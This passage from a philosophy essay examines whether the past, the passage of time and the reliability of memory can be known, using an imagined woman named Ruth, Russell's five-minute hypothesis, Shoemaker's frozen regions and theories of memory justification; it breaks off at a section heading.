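Even if the extensional model is true, Ruth does not judge that the D followed the C until the C has stopped. Someone who came into existence at that point, with a suitable trace of the C in her brain, might make the same judgement and be wrong, because she would only seem to have heard the succession. She would be like George IV, who believed he was acquainted with a battle he had not attended. An externalist can say that Ruth knows she heard both notes because she did hear them and is reliable about such things, but a sceptic will point out that she cannot check this from the inside.

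The argument can still give Ruth some confidence, though far less than the certainty Descartes wanted. If she has a credence of 0.6 in the extensional model and no doubt about the other premises, she should be at least 0.6 confident that she existed a moment ago.

### Moore and Russell on immediate memory

G. E. Moore, Russell's colleague at Cambridge, thought that we can be conscious of something that has only just gone, even though we no longer perceive it directly. Shardlow's *The experience and knowledge of time, through Russell and Moore* traces the idea from Moore's lectures of 1910–11 to Russell's work over the next two years. Suppose Ruth saw a cat a few seconds ago and now pictures it. She may know that the picture is not quite right. Moore argued that to know this, she must be able to compare the picture with what she saw, so what she saw must also be before her mind in some way.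 He admitted that this kind of consciousness was "obscure" and that he could say little more about it.

Moore's argument is too weak to answer a sceptic. Ruth might judge that her picture of the cat is wrong because it is blurred and she believes that cats are not blurred, or because she remembers as a fact that this cat had white paws. Someone who had never seen the cat could also feel that the picture did not match.

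Russell agreed with Moore that there was such an awareness, and called it immediate memory. On Shardlow's reading, which differs from the usual one, Russell thought in 1913 that immediate memory begins where the specious present ends. Ruth hears both the C and the D as present. She can learn from this that one came before the other, but "knowledge of the past is not thus obtainable". So if "now" means the instant at which the D sounds, the extensional argument shows that Ruth existed before now, but if "now" means the whole specious present, it shows only that she has existed for all of it.

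By 1921 Russell was using "immediate memory" for the period in which a sensation fades, and he thought that this fading gives us our experience of succession. He also thought that people need memory to know their own sensations. Stubenberg explains in *Experience* that, on this theory, a sensation of red is not yet knowledge of anything. A person becomes conscious of it when an image copies it and she believes "this occurred" about what the image stands for. If Russell was right, Ruth cannot give up all memory and keep her knowledge of the note she is hearing. Santayana reached a similar position by another route. He decided that one has to take even the existence of one's present experience on faith, because one can affirm it only in a further thought.

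### How little the argument secures

If the extensional model is correct and Ruth really is hearing a succession, she has existed for perhaps half a second, or a second and a half on the longest of the philosophers' estimates above. By comparison, a forty-year-old has lived for about 1.26 billion seconds.

Even the half-second figure is uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes how long an experience lasts by the clock from how long it feels. A one-millisecond flash can cause a visual experience lasting 100 to 400 milliseconds, and some drugs are said to make a few hours feel like centuries. We normally match felt time to clock time by checking clocks and remembering the results. Without memory, Ruth can say that her experience had an earlier part, but not how many milliseconds ago it began.

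She also learns very little from the argument about what happened. She might have dreamt both notes, in which case there was no radio and no sound. The argument shows that one part of her experience came before another, but not that time passes. Its conclusions could all be true even if the world began two seconds ago, with her apparent memories of Monday already in place.

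## Whether the passage of time can be verified

Suppose Ruth gets her memory back and it is accurate in every detail. She knows that lunch on Monday lasted forty minutes, that the walk home came after it, and that her shoes were dry before the rain and wet afterwards. These are facts about duration, order and change, and she could write them down without saying what day it is. The claim that time passes adds that the present has moved on since the lunch.

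In 1908 the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart distinguished two ways of placing events in time. What he named the A series places them as past, present or future, and the B series places them as earlier or later than one another. Monday's lunch never changes its place in the B series, because it is always earlier than the walk home after it. In the A series it was future on Sunday, present on Monday and past on Tuesday. A-theorists think this change is real, and that time passes because of it. B-theorists think the order of earlier and later is all there is to time. On their view "now" refers to whatever time the speaker is at, just as "here" refers to wherever the speaker is.

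McTaggart concluded that time is unreal because he thought that it requires the A series and that the A series is contradictory, since every event would have to be past, present and future. The obvious reply is that an event is these things successively, but McTaggart thought that this reintroduced the contradiction. Other critics object that if time passes, it must pass at some rate, and that "one second per second" is not a rate. In *The Passage of Time*, Prosser (2013) offers a way to make sense of time passing at one second per second, although he is a B-theorist.

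*Relational Passage of Time* defends the view that passage is only one thing coming after another. Ruth can verify passage in this sense with any evidence that one event followed another. The A-theorist means something more by passage, and it is harder to say whether she could verify that.

### The argument from experience

Most A-theorists appeal to how time seems:

1. It seems to us that time passes.
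2. The best explanation of this is that time does pass.
3. So we have good reason to believe that time passes.

D. C. Williams denied that time passes, but he thought the most convincing reason to believe that it does was that we feel ourselves caught up in "the jerk and whoosh of process".

Huw Price replied in 1996 by asking how things would seem if time did not flow. In a world with all the same events as ours, laid out in a fixed four-dimensional block, every state of Ruth's brain would have a counterpart at the corresponding place. Ruth's counterpart would then presumably have the same experiences as Ruth, including the feeling that time is passing.

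Prosser (2013) gives a more careful version in *Passage and Perception*. A-theorists and B-theorists agree about where matter is at each time and about the laws of physics. If a person's experience depends on the physical state of the world, they should also agree about what she experiences. Ruth's experience is therefore neutral between the two theories, just as her present evidence was neutral between an old world and Russell's young one.

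Tim Maudlin objects that Price has assumed too much. Maudlin thinks physical processes are dynamic by nature, so a static block would contain no processes, and there is no reason to suppose it would contain any minds. Prosser answers that only someone who already believes in passage should accept this, because B-theorists think that we live in such a block and are conscious in it.

This reply seems right as far as it goes, but a person who has not made up her mind might give Maudlin's view some credence. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 that time passes, and thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a world without passage would have no minds in it. The fact that she is conscious should then raise her credence to about 0.53, regardless of how time feels to her.

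An A-theorist can also fall back on externalism. If time does pass, perhaps Ruth perceives it passing, just as people with hands see their hands although a brain in a vat would have the same experience. Prosser allows that nothing so far rules this out, but the externalist position doesn't help anyone find out whether time passes.

### Whether anyone could feel time pass

Prosser (2007) also argues for a stronger conclusion in *Could We Experience the Passage of Time?*, that we could not experience passage even if it were real. His main premises are that each person's experiences depend, by the laws of nature, on the physical state of the world, and that passage makes no difference to that state. When Ruth says "the afternoon is flying by", physics can in principle explain how her lips move without mentioning passage. If passage has no influence on what she feels or says, she is not feeling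 it or reporting it.

One might answer that passage is a background condition for everything that happens, like the value of Planck's constant, which never causes an event by itself. Prosser replies that physicists can measure Planck's constant and need it for their predictions, and that neither is true of passage.

In his 2013 paper, Prosser uses Maudlin's view to argue against the A-theorist. If no experience could exist without passage, then the taste of coffee requires passage as much as the feeling of time flowing does. Something else would have to make the feeling, but not the taste, a perception of passage, and Prosser thinks nothing could.

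From there he concludes that time does not pass. He argues that we understand what "passage" means only through experience, so if our experiences are not of passage, nothing in the world counts as passage. He compares this with discovering that sensations of red came from a brain process unconnected to the objects we call red. We would then say that those objects had never been red in the way we thought.

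In *Some thoughts on Experiencing Time*, Skow questions the claim that nothing could detect passage, and in *Feel the flow*, Baron (2017) defends the A-theory against two arguments that experience gives it no support. The premise an A-theorist has most reason to resist is that passage makes no physical difference. Physicists can write their equations without mentioning passage, but an A-theorist can say that the equations describe what happens, and that nothing would happen without passage. B-theorists will deny this. So Prosser's case that experience does not favour passage is much stronger than his case that passage is impossible.

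### What people say about it

The argument from experience also fails if time does not seem to pass. Some B-theorists hold that we experience motion, change and succession, all of which can exist in a block universe, and that people misdescribe this experience when they say they feel time flowing. On this view, there is no illusion of passage to explain.

Until recently, the evidence on whether time seems to pass came almost entirely from philosophers and physicists writing about their own experience. In *An Empirical Investigation of Purported Passage Phenomenology*, Latham, Miller and Norton (2020) surveyed 321 and 327 US residents in two online experiments. Participants rated statements such as "I can feel time passing" and "It feels like time is whizzing towards me" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also rated a negative version of each statement, which the researchers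 scored in reverse, so a score above 4 always meant that time seemed to pass.

In the first experiment, the average scores were 4.74 for the positive versions and 4.34 for the negative ones. In the second, they were 4.99 and 4.06. Latham and colleagues had expected strong agreement. They suggest that the experience, or what we can infer from it about the world, is ambiguous, and that people therefore partly follow the wording of the question. Participants agreed rather more with statements that described them as moving through time.

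The researchers then described two universes, one in which time passes and one in which it does not, and asked which was more like ours. People who reported feeling passage more strongly were no more likely to choose the universe with passage, and in the first experiment they were slightly less likely to. Many participants had trouble with the descriptions, so these comparisons covered only the 213 and 164 people who answered at least two of three comprehension questions correctly.

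Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring people’s beliefs about the experience of time*, found much stronger agreement among 429 adults, about half of them surveyed online and half at public events. On a scale from 0 to 100, 83% of participants scored "I feel time passing" above the midpoint, and the most common score was 100. Participants also ranked four descriptions of what it means for time to pass. Of the 358 people whose answers the researchers could classify, 72.9% said they experienced passage and ranked one of the two A-theoretic descriptions first.

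Shardlow and colleagues think the earlier study may have found weaker agreement because it used metaphors, such as time being a river, which people hesitate to endorse completely. This is plausible, but their own figure of 72.9% may be too high. They counted "What time is now changes" as an A-theoretic description, but a B-theorist can accept that the time is different from what it was five minutes ago. About 54% of participants ranked first the more clearly A-theoretic description, that things move from the future to the present to the past.

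Together the studies suggest that most people believe they feel time passing, though perhaps not as vividly as philosophers have assumed. The studies are relevant only to the first premise of the argument. If Price is right, people in a block universe would answer the questionnaires identically.

### Shoemaker's frozen regions

Participants in the second study also agreed strongly (81 out of 100 on average) that "time passes even if nothing changes". Aristotle thought this was impossible. We measure time by changes, such as the movement of a shadow or a clock hand, and nobody could notice a period in which nothing changed, since noticing is a change. Allowing for such periods also seems to invite scepticism, because billions of changeless years might have passed since Ruth's last meal while her watch advanced by only an hour.

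In *Time Without Change*, Shoemaker (1969) described a world whose inhabitants could have evidence of a changeless period. All its matter is in three regions, A, B and C. From time to time, everything in one region stops for exactly a year. People in the other regions can see the freeze but cannot enter the frozen region. When the freeze ends, they find that eggs laid just before it are still fresh and a glass of beer still has its foam. A man who was stopped mid-sentence finishes the sentence without noticing any interruption.

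The inhabitants keep records and find that A freezes every third year, B every fourth and C every fifth. A and B should therefore freeze together every twelfth year, A and C every fifteenth, and B and C every twentieth, and people in the remaining region see that they do. All three should freeze together every sixtieth year, because 60 is the smallest number divisible by 3, 4 and 5. Nobody sees this happen. People in all three regions go straight from the end of year 59 to the start of year 61, and the later freezes arrive on schedule.

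| Region | Last freeze before year 60 | Next freeze after it | Usual number of unfrozen years between freezes | Unfrozen years between these two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 63 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 56 | 64 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 55 | 65 | 4 | 8 |

All three gaps are exactly twice the usual length, as one would expect if each region had gone through a freeze that nobody saw. A critic can explain the same observations by saying that there was no year without change and that all three regions skip a freeze every fifty-nine years. Shoemaker prefers the original rule because it is simpler and has no exceptions.

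In case this advantage seems too slight, he adds a detail. Suppose that freezes vary in length but always last more than six months, and that before each one people in the region find it hard to move their limbs. The longer this sluggishness lasts, the longer the freeze. In the sixtieth year it indicates freezes of seven months, but only four months are possible unless all three regions were frozen together for part of the time. To avoid a total freeze, the critic now has to make exceptions to several well-tested regularities in the same year.

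The objection that nobody could observe a total freeze is weak. Kierland points out in *Time may pass even in a universe that doesn't change* that nobody ever observes a time when everyone is asleep, yet we do not conclude that somebody is always awake.

It is harder to explain how a total freeze could end. Nothing changes during it, so the world is in the same state at the last moment as at the first. If that state were enough to restart things, it would have restarted them immediately. Shoemaker suggests that things might restart because the world has been in that state for a whole year. He admits that we would never accept such an explanation in our own world. If things exploded whenever they had been red for an hour, for example, we would look for a hidden fuse. But he sees no reason why people in a very different world could not be justified in accepting it. He also concedes that if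 the mere length of a freeze can have effects, it is harder to deny that growing older is itself a kind of change.

Warmbrod argues in *Time, change and time without change* that Shoemaker's argument is unsound on a plausible account of how we measure time, but that a revised version succeeds.

Even if Shoemaker's argument works, the inhabitants verify a duration without change, not passage in the A-theorist's sense. Shoemaker deliberately sets aside the supposed change of events from future to past. A B-theorist can describe the sixtieth year as a stretch of the block universe in which every moment is alike.

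### Pauses that nobody could notice

Schwitzgebel (2024) suggests in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* that a simulator might pause us without our realising it, or rewind us to a save point. The program that runs the simulation computes each state from the previous one. If the simulator stops it between two states and restarts it a century later, the next state is the same as it would have been without the pause. Ruth's watch would show no gap, because it stopped when she did. The simulator could also run the program slowly, taking an hour to compute each second of her life. Her thoughts would slow down as much as her clocks, so the second would feel normal to her.

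Things go on changing outside the simulation during a pause of this kind, so it is not time without change. Its end is also easy to explain, since somebody outside restarts the program. It is more like a local freeze that nobody in another region can report. If the simulator paused different parts of the world separately and at regular intervals, the inhabitants could reason as Shoemaker's do. But if the whole world always stops at once and the pauses leave no trace, they have no evidence to reason from.

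Shoemaker does not rule out changeless intervals that nobody could ever detect, but they could not be part of the simplest explanation of what we observe, so it would never be sensible to believe in them. This gives Ruth a good reason not to believe that her world stopped last night. That reason would be weaker if she had other grounds for thinking that she lived in a simulation. Ordinary computers constantly suspend one program to run another, so she might then expect some pauses, though she could not tell when they happened or how long they lasted.

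Pauses would make far fewer of her beliefs false than Russell's hypothesis would. Monday's lunch would still have happened before the walk home and lasted forty minutes by every clock in her world. She would be wrong only about how much time had passed outside it.

Rewinding is more troubling. Suppose Ruth and her brother quarrel over lunch, and the simulator then restores the world to its state at noon, with a small change that makes the second lunch friendly. Ruth correctly remembers the friendly lunch, but the quarrel also took place, and no memory or record of it exists anywhere in her world. Her memories are accurate but incomplete, and no investigation she could carry out would show that anything is missing.

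### How one knows that it is now

Some A-theorists face a doubt about the present. On the growing-block theory, which C. D. Broad defended in 1923, the past and the present exist but the future does not. The world grows as new events come into existence, and the present is its newest part.

Craig Bourne and David Braddon-Mitchell raised the same objection to this theory in the early 2000s. If the past exists, then Monday's lunch exists, and Ruth is there eating it. She believes that she is in the present, on the same kind of evidence she has on Tuesday, but she is wrong because the edge has moved on. So how does she know on Tuesday that she isn't wrong again? If she thinks "this is the present" once a day for forty years, the block contains about 14,600 of these thoughts, and at most one is at the edge. Each was true when she first had it, but this does not tell her which one she is having.

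Peter Forrest replied to Braddon-Mitchell that the past is real but dead. On his view only people at the edge are conscious, so anyone who wonders whether she is in the present can be sure that she is. This answers the objection, but Forrest must then accept that Monday's lunch still exists, with two people at the table and food in their mouths, and that neither of them tastes anything. Ruth's brain on Monday would also have the same physical description before and after the edge moved on, although she was conscious only before.

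Presentists, who think that only the present exists, avoid the problem more easily, because on their view no past Ruth exists to be mistaken. But they have to explain what makes her memories of Monday true if Monday does not exist. Builes, in *Look at the time!*, extends the objection to the growing block and argues that one can get evidence about which times exist by looking at the time.

For a B-theorist the doubt does not arise. When Ruth thinks "it is now", she refers to the day on which she thinks it, so she is right whether she thinks it on Monday or Tuesday, just as a person who thinks "I am here" is right wherever she is. But she may still be wrong about which day it is, and to find out she has to rely on her phone, or on remembering that yesterday was Monday.

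## Whether memory can be trusted without relying on memory

Remembering that yesterday was Monday tells Ruth what day it is only if her memory is trustworthy. Moon, in *Skepticism and Memory*, sets out an argument that nobody can know whether it is, and that memory therefore gives us no knowledge at all:

1. I can know something on the basis of a faculty only if I know that the faculty is reliable.
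2. I cannot know that my memory is reliable.
3. So I cannot know anything on the basis of my memory.

A faculty is a power of the mind, such as sight or memory, and it is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. We apply something like the first premise in everyday life. If Ruth's brother tells her that a herbal tea lowers blood pressure, but adds that he read this on a website and has no idea how accurate the site is, she will conclude that he doesn't know it, though he may be right.

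This argument depends only on how hard it is to show that memory is reliable, whereas Russell's describes a world in which memory goes wrong.

### Why a good record is not enough

People rely on memory when they defend it by pointing to its past successes, as most would. Suppose Ruth remembers where she parked and finds her car there. All she can observe now is the car in the street. To count this as a success for her memory, she has to remember where she expected the car to be before she looked. If she lists a hundred such successes, she relies on memory for at least ninety-nine of them.

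Outside checks also depend on memory. A diary is good evidence only if she remembers that she kept it honestly. She could ask a friend, but as *Epistemology Notes* points out, testimony takes time, so believing that someone has testified presupposes memory.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning epistemically circular, because the reasoner uses a faculty to conclude that the same faculty is reliable. It is not logically circular, since "my memory is reliable" is not one of its premises.

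In 1942 Roy Harrod tried to justify trust in memory without assuming that memory is reliable, using a very short prediction. A man sees a flash of lightning and, drawing on his memory of such things, expects it to end. It ends within the same specious present as his prediction, so he does not have to remember making the prediction. Moon accepts that this gives memory a little support. But one success is a poor basis for trusting a whole faculty, and to add a second success the man must remember the first. Moon concludes that any reasoning in favour of memory will be either too simple to justify trusting it or so complicated that one needs memory to follow it.

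By the time the sceptic reaches the conclusion of Moon's argument, she is relying on her memory of the premises, so if the conclusion is true, she is not justified in accepting it. Hasan's *The Reliability of Memory* uses an example of Richard Fumerton's to explain why it would still be a mistake to ignore her. In the example, a community settles questions by consulting an eight ball, a toy that displays random answers. One day somebody asks the ball whether it is reliable, and it displays "No". The believers can reply that the doubter is not justified in trusting the ball's answer, but they still have a problem, because the method they rely on has produced the answer that it is unreliable.

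### Default justification

One reply to the argument is that its first premise demands too much. A small boy who sees biscuits on a plate knows that they are there, even if he has never wondered whether his eyes are reliable. Moon suggests a weaker condition, that a person can know something on the basis of a faculty only if she has no good reason to doubt that the faculty is reliable. This still explains why Ruth's brother does not know about the tea, since websites are often wrong. It also allows for doubts about particular memories. If Ruth remembers impressing everyone at a party, but knows that drink makes her overrate her own wit, she does not know that she impressed them. But this gives her no reason to doubt that there was a party, let alone her memory as a whole.

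A person can have no reason to doubt a belief and still have no reason to hold it. John Pollock thought that seeming to remember something is a reason to believe it. On his view, Ruth's apparent memory of the lunch justifies her in believing that it happened, unless she has evidence that it didn't or that her recollection of it can't be trusted. She does not first have to show that her memory is reliable.

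The common objection to this view is that it lets carelessly formed beliefs become justified. Suppose Ruth once guessed, for no good reason, that the library closes at six, and years later seems to remember that it does. As Schroer explains the problem in *Memory Foundationalism and the Problem of Unforgotten Carelessness*, Ruth seems to have acquired a justification for a belief that had none. If she also seems to remember guessing, Pollock can say that this counts against the belief. If she has forgotten the guess, he has to accept that the belief is now justified.

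Teroni, in *The Epistemological Disunity of Memory*, adds that we remember much of what we do without any special impression of remembering. A man who learned long ago that Dreyfus was innocent may simply say so when asked. It would be odd to call his belief unjustified because he has no feeling of remembering it, and just as odd to think better of his neighbour's belief in an alien landing because it comes with that feeling. Teroni's objection concerns remembered facts. He thinks present impressions are much better at justifying memories of events, such as Ruth's lunch.

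Huemer (1999), in *The Problem of Memory Knowledge*, rejects both the view that a memory experience provides a new foundation for a belief and the view that memory merely preserves an old justification. His theory combines parts of the two. If Ruth forms a new belief because she seems to remember something, she has default justification for it. If she already held the belief, remembering it does not make it better justified than it was before, so her guess about the library is no better justified when she remembers it.

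This handles carelessness better, but it has the odd consequence that two people who are exactly alike can differ in whether their belief is justified. Suppose a copy of Ruth came into existence five minutes ago with the same apparent memory of the library's hours. The copy never guessed the hours, so if she now forms the belief for the first time because she seems to remember them, she is justified and Ruth is not, even though the copy has never been near a library.

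Tyler Burge puts more emphasis on memory's role in preserving support for beliefs. When Ruth adds up a long bill, memory, in Burge's view as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, keeps the support she had for each step in place while she works on the next. She doesn't treat "I remember that the first column came to 46" as a further piece of evidence. This describes well how people reason and explains why they don't stop to vouch for their memories at every line. But memory can preserve only support that Ruth had earlier, and if there was no earlier time, she had none.

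### Reliabilism

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows that the process is reliable. For a belief stored in memory, Alvin Goldman requires that the belief was justified when it entered memory and that memory is conditionally reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs when given true ones. A good photocopier is conditionally reliable in a similar sense, since it copies a forgery as accurately as an honest letter.

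If reliabilism is true, Moon's argument fails at its first premise. Ruth can then know that she had lunch with her brother without having considered how good her memory is. She may even be able to learn that her memory is reliable from its track record, since she could know each success she remembers.

Many philosophers find that last step too easy. Fumerton calls the use of memory to justify memory "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity". Moon defends the step by drawing on Michael Bergmann, who thinks such circularity does harm only if the person already seriously doubts the faculty, or ought to. On this view, a person may use her memory to learn about memory itself as long as she has no such doubt and no reason for one.

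Bergmann's condition seems right for most people, but it leaves out those with the greatest interest in the question. A reader of Russell's hypothesis who seriously begins to wonder whether yesterday happened no longer meets the condition, even if her memory is excellent. Finding the hypothesis interesting need not amount to serious doubt, so most readers of Russell probably still meet it. Moon endorses the reply but admits that something about it still feels illegitimate to him.

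Reliabilism is also open to the usual objection to externalism. It implies that Ruth knows a great deal *if* her memory is reliable, but she wanted to know whether it is.

### Agreement among memories

Ruth's memories support one another. She seems to remember the rain, the wet shoes and the missed bus that made her walk, and these fit together much better than a random collection of images would. C. I. Lewis, an American philosopher, argued in 1946 that this mutual support is what justifies memory. Van Cleve explains in *Why Coherence Is not Enough* that Lewis's theory has two parts. Whatever a person seems to remember is slightly credible just because she seems to remember it. Agreement among many such memories can then make them credible enough to rely on. Lewis compared such memories to witnesses who are individually unreliable but independently tell the same story.

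Suppose Ruth wonders whether it snowed one June day when she was nine. Before consulting her memories of the day, she gives this a credence of 0.01. She then finds that she has ten apparent memories of it, including a white playground, cold hands and a teacher sending everyone home. Suppose that each is twice as likely to exist if it snowed as if it didn't, and that they are independent, so that one does not bring another with it. Each memory then doubles the odds in favour of snow:

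$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 2^{10}\approx 10.3$$

Odds of 10.3 to 1 correspond to a credence of about 0.91. Each memory was weak evidence on its own. The first, for example, raised her credence only from 0.01 to 0.02.

If each memory is equally likely whether or not it snowed, each one multiplies the odds of snow by 1. Her credence is therefore still 0.01 after ten memories, or after any other number.

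| Agreeing memories | Starting at 0.01, each twice as likely if it snowed | Starting at 0.01, each equally likely either way | Starting at 0.0001, each twice as likely if it snowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Whether the memories are independent matters as much as the numbers. If all ten of Ruth's memories come from a story her grandmother liked to tell, they amount to one piece of evidence, and her credence should be about 0.02.

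Lewis himself held that agreement cannot create credibility where there was none, and the column of unchanging figures shows why. In *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, Olsson (2002) makes a similar point with novels. The chapters of a well-constructed novel agree with one another, perhaps better than real events do, but nobody takes this as evidence that the story is true, because the author would have made them agree whether or not it was.

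Laurence BonJour thought Lewis had conceded too much. He argued that if several habitual liars independently tell the same story, the best explanation is still that it is true. Van Cleve tests this with a formula of Huemer's. Two witnesses glimpse a number plate, and each has only a 0.3 chance of getting the last digit right. If both say 7, the probability that it was a 7 is 0.62. BonJour is right that a witness can be mistaken most of the time and still be useful. But these witnesses do better than guessing, which would be right one time in ten. If they were only guessing, their agreement would not be evidence that the digit was a 7, so Lewis's requirement still holds in a weaker form.

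Olsson's criticism concerns the optimistic half of Lewis's theory. Olsson and Shogenji (2004), in *Can we trust our memories?*, find that Lewis was essentially right that agreement cannot help unless the individual memories already have some credibility. But Lewis's claim that agreement makes memories credible enough to rely on depends on the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give equal probability to possibilities one has no reason to choose between. Huemer's formula for the number plate, for example, treats the ten digits as equally likely at the start. If the probability of a 7 had been 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the witnesses' errors were spread evenly over the other digits, the same two reports would have raised it only to about 0.13.

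The last column of the table shows the same thing for the snow. Ten agreeing memories make snow very probable if Ruth starts with a probability of 0.01, but leave it improbable if she starts with 0.0001. In practice she can choose a starting figure because she remembers something about the climate. A person who has set memory aside has to divide her credence among all the pasts the world might have had, and it is far from obvious how to count them or why each should get an equal share.

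The factor of two is also hard to justify without memory. Russell argued in 1948 that one fact can make another probable only if we assume some law connecting them. Van Cleve gives the example of a man who seems to remember seeing and smelling a skunk last night, seems to remember that the lid was on the dustbin, and now sees rubbish all over the ground. His memories and what he sees support one another only because skunks smell and get into dustbins, and he learned that from experience he now has to remember. Van Cleve concludes that Lewis's theory needs a further assumption, either that individual memories can justify beliefs without any agreement, as defenders of default justification think, or that agreement can justify beliefs without anyone knowing that the memories agree, as a reliabilist could say.

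Even with that help, agreement is not evidence against the five-minute hypothesis. People in Russell's world have exactly the memories we have, so their memories agree just as ours do. Ruth's ten apparent memories are certain to exist both in a world with an ordinary past in which it snowed that June and in a world that copies the first one's present state but began five minutes ago. Each memory therefore multiplies the odds between the two worlds by 1, as in the unchanging column.

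Agreement among memories does count against a young world in which people's apparent memories are random. In such a world, Ruth would be very unlikely to have ten memories of the same snowfall, and her brother would be very unlikely to have matching ones. Russell's version avoids this problem because people in it have the same apparent memories that an ordinary past would have produced.

### Explaining a match between memory and experience

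Richard Brandt argued in 1955 that the reliability of memory is the best explanation of how well our beliefs about the past and about science fit together. He rejected the idea that the world had only just begun, calling it a fantasy without evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this hypothesis needs no further evidence to be a rival, because it fits the data equally well. It also questions whether Brandt can use his data without already relying on memory. Nobody surveys all her beliefs in an instant, so anyone who finds that they fit together has used memory to keep track of them.

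Someone who uses only what fits into a single specious present has much less to explain. Moon gives the example of a person who sees a computer and has an apparent memory of her tenth birthday. The sight and the apparent memory are so loosely related that the reliability of memory does not explain them.

Hasan accepts this restriction and looks for a better pair. His data are an apparent memory and a present experience that matches it, and a person can be aware of both at once. He does not assume that there was a past or that there is a world outside the mind. Ruth seems to remember hearing crickets for some time, and she hears chirping now. Of all the experiences she could be having, this is the kind she should expect if the memory is accurate. Hasan thinks a better explanation than coincidence is that she did hear chirping, which is why she seems to remember it, and that a sound that has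 gone on for a while is likely to go on a little longer. That last step relies on induction, which Harrod thought reason could justify without help from experience.

Robert Coburn objected to Harrod that other hypotheses explain the present experience even better. Suppose the crickets have been chirping in ten-minute bursts, with ten-minute breaks, for just over ten hours, and the latest burst began thirty seconds ago. This pattern would make the present chirping very likely, but Ruth's memory of hearing them chirp continuously for several minutes would be false. Hasan answers that this explains the sound but not why she has an apparent memory that fits it. Any hypothesis that explains both while making the memory false needs a further cause, such as a deceiver who produces the memory and the sound together, whereas an accurate memory needs only one connection, from the earlier chirping to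 the present recollection.

He then generalises from a single case. Suppose you think of a number up to a billion, and someone correctly tells you it is 801,044,193. One trial is enough to suspect that they can somehow read your mind. They would probably have been right about another number too. Similarly, if the match between Ruth's memory and her hearing is no accident, her memory would probably have been accurate even if it had been about something else.

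A single match may seem to prove less than this. If it suddenly seems to Norman that the President is in New York, and the television confirms it, he should not conclude that he is clairvoyant. Hasan answers that Norman already knows that presidents are often in New York, so the coincidence is not very surprising, whereas someone who assumes nothing about the world could be having any experience at all. This is reasonable, but it again depends on how a person with no background knowledge should spread her credence over the possibilities. Hasan concedes that the justification may be modest, and hopes to use it as a starting point for more complicated arguments.

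It is also doubtful that Ruth can make the inference in the time available. She has to hold in mind the match, the explanation, why it explains the match, and why rival explanations are worse. Some psychologists think people can attend to only about four things at once, and each of Ruth's four is complicated. Hasan points out that people can group several items into one, and that the studies mostly measure working memory, not awareness. So it remains possible that the inference fits, which is all he claims.

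The crickets are not evidence against Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago. If they have been chirping for the last minute, Ruth's memory of the chirping is genuine even on that hypothesis, and the match is no coincidence. A familiar song is a better example. Ruth seems to remember how the next line goes, and then the radio plays it. On the ordinary view, she heard the song years ago. On Russell's hypothesis, her memory of the tune and the radio station's recording came into existence separately and happened to match, unless something made them match. The ordinary view has an advantage because it explains the match with a single cause. How much this should raise Ruth's confidence depends on how much more credible a simple explanation is than a complicated one, which she cannot learn from the match itself.

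### A dilemma for the sceptic

In *Forgetting memory skepticism*, Frise and McCain (2020) defend the more limited claim that memory is conditionally reliable. They begin with the dilemma that either memory works well enough for people to have beliefs or it does not.

People need concepts to have beliefs, and they need memory to keep those concepts. If memory did not work, they would therefore have no beliefs. Frise and McCain say that memory scepticism would then be harmless, because no one could hold an unreasonable belief.

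Suppose instead that memory works well enough for us to have beliefs. Then the sceptic has to admit that it keeps a great deal of information in usable order. The simplest explanation is that memory usually gives back what it took in, with few changes. If so, true beliefs that go in will mostly come out true.

Frise and McCain compare the sceptic to someone who takes cold cauliflower out of a refrigerator and suggests that it cools only cauliflower. This could be true, but only if cauliflower were special in some way or the refrigerator had a strange mechanism inside. Similarly, a memory that preserved everything a person needs to have beliefs, but regularly turned true beliefs into false ones, would need an extra mechanism to change them.

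The same argument applies to memory because memory helps to make belief possible. It would not vindicate every source of belief. People could still have beliefs however badly their eyesight worked, so having beliefs is no evidence that they see well. Nor does it show that wishful thinking is reliable.

It is strange to call the first half of the dilemma "harmless", because a sceptic who says that we know nothing would be right about creatures with no beliefs, even if those creatures are not being unreasonable. But few sceptics will want to defend this option, since anyone who can understand the argument presumably has some beliefs. The second half is easier to attack. Ruth might keep the concepts of lunch and Monday while her memory moved many events to the wrong day. Psychologists now think that people partly rebuild their memories when they recall them, so it is plausible that memory makes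 changes. Frise and McCain allow for rebuilding, and say that it may help memory to work more efficiently. We would need experiments to find out whether it also does much damage.

They also deny that their argument is harmfully circular. Ruth needs memory to follow it, but she doesn't have to accept any of its premises on the basis of memory. Citing her memory's past successes would be different, because her recollections would then be the evidence. They add that nobody can defend a fundamental faculty without using it. This seems fair, since one cannot defend logic without drawing inferences either, and few people consider that a reason to distrust logic.

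But conditional reliability is compatible with Russell's hypothesis, as Frise and McCain acknowledge. In the world Russell imagines, memory may work perfectly from the first second, preserving the false beliefs with which everyone began.

### Knowledge, justification and permission

Ruth and her five-minute-old copy are each sure that she herself had lunch on Monday. Only reliabilism and Burge's view that memory preserves earlier support can give Ruth something her copy lacks. If Ruth's memory is reliable and she was right to believe at the time that she was having lunch, she knows that she had it. The copy does not know that she had lunch on Monday, because her belief is false.

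The other replies offer justification to both women. On Pollock's theory, the copy is as justified as Ruth in believing that she ate lunch, although the copy never did. Lewis's theory raises their credences equally, provided those credences start out the same. If Hasan's inference works, each woman has some reason to trust her apparent memories, though perhaps not a strong one. Frise and McCain give both women a reason to think that memory does not corrupt true beliefs, but not a reason to think that there was a lunch.

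Moon's weaker condition, taken alone, only permits people to rely on memory while nobody has a good reason to doubt it. It provides no evidence that memory is accurate. BonJour, who doubts that anyone can justify memory without relying on it, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He points out that a person who resolved to stop believing what she remembers would have to remember her resolution in order to keep it. Memory scepticism therefore cannot guide what anyone believes in the way that doubts about a newspaper can, and Ruth may as well go on believing that Monday happened.

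## What experiments show about false and accurate memories

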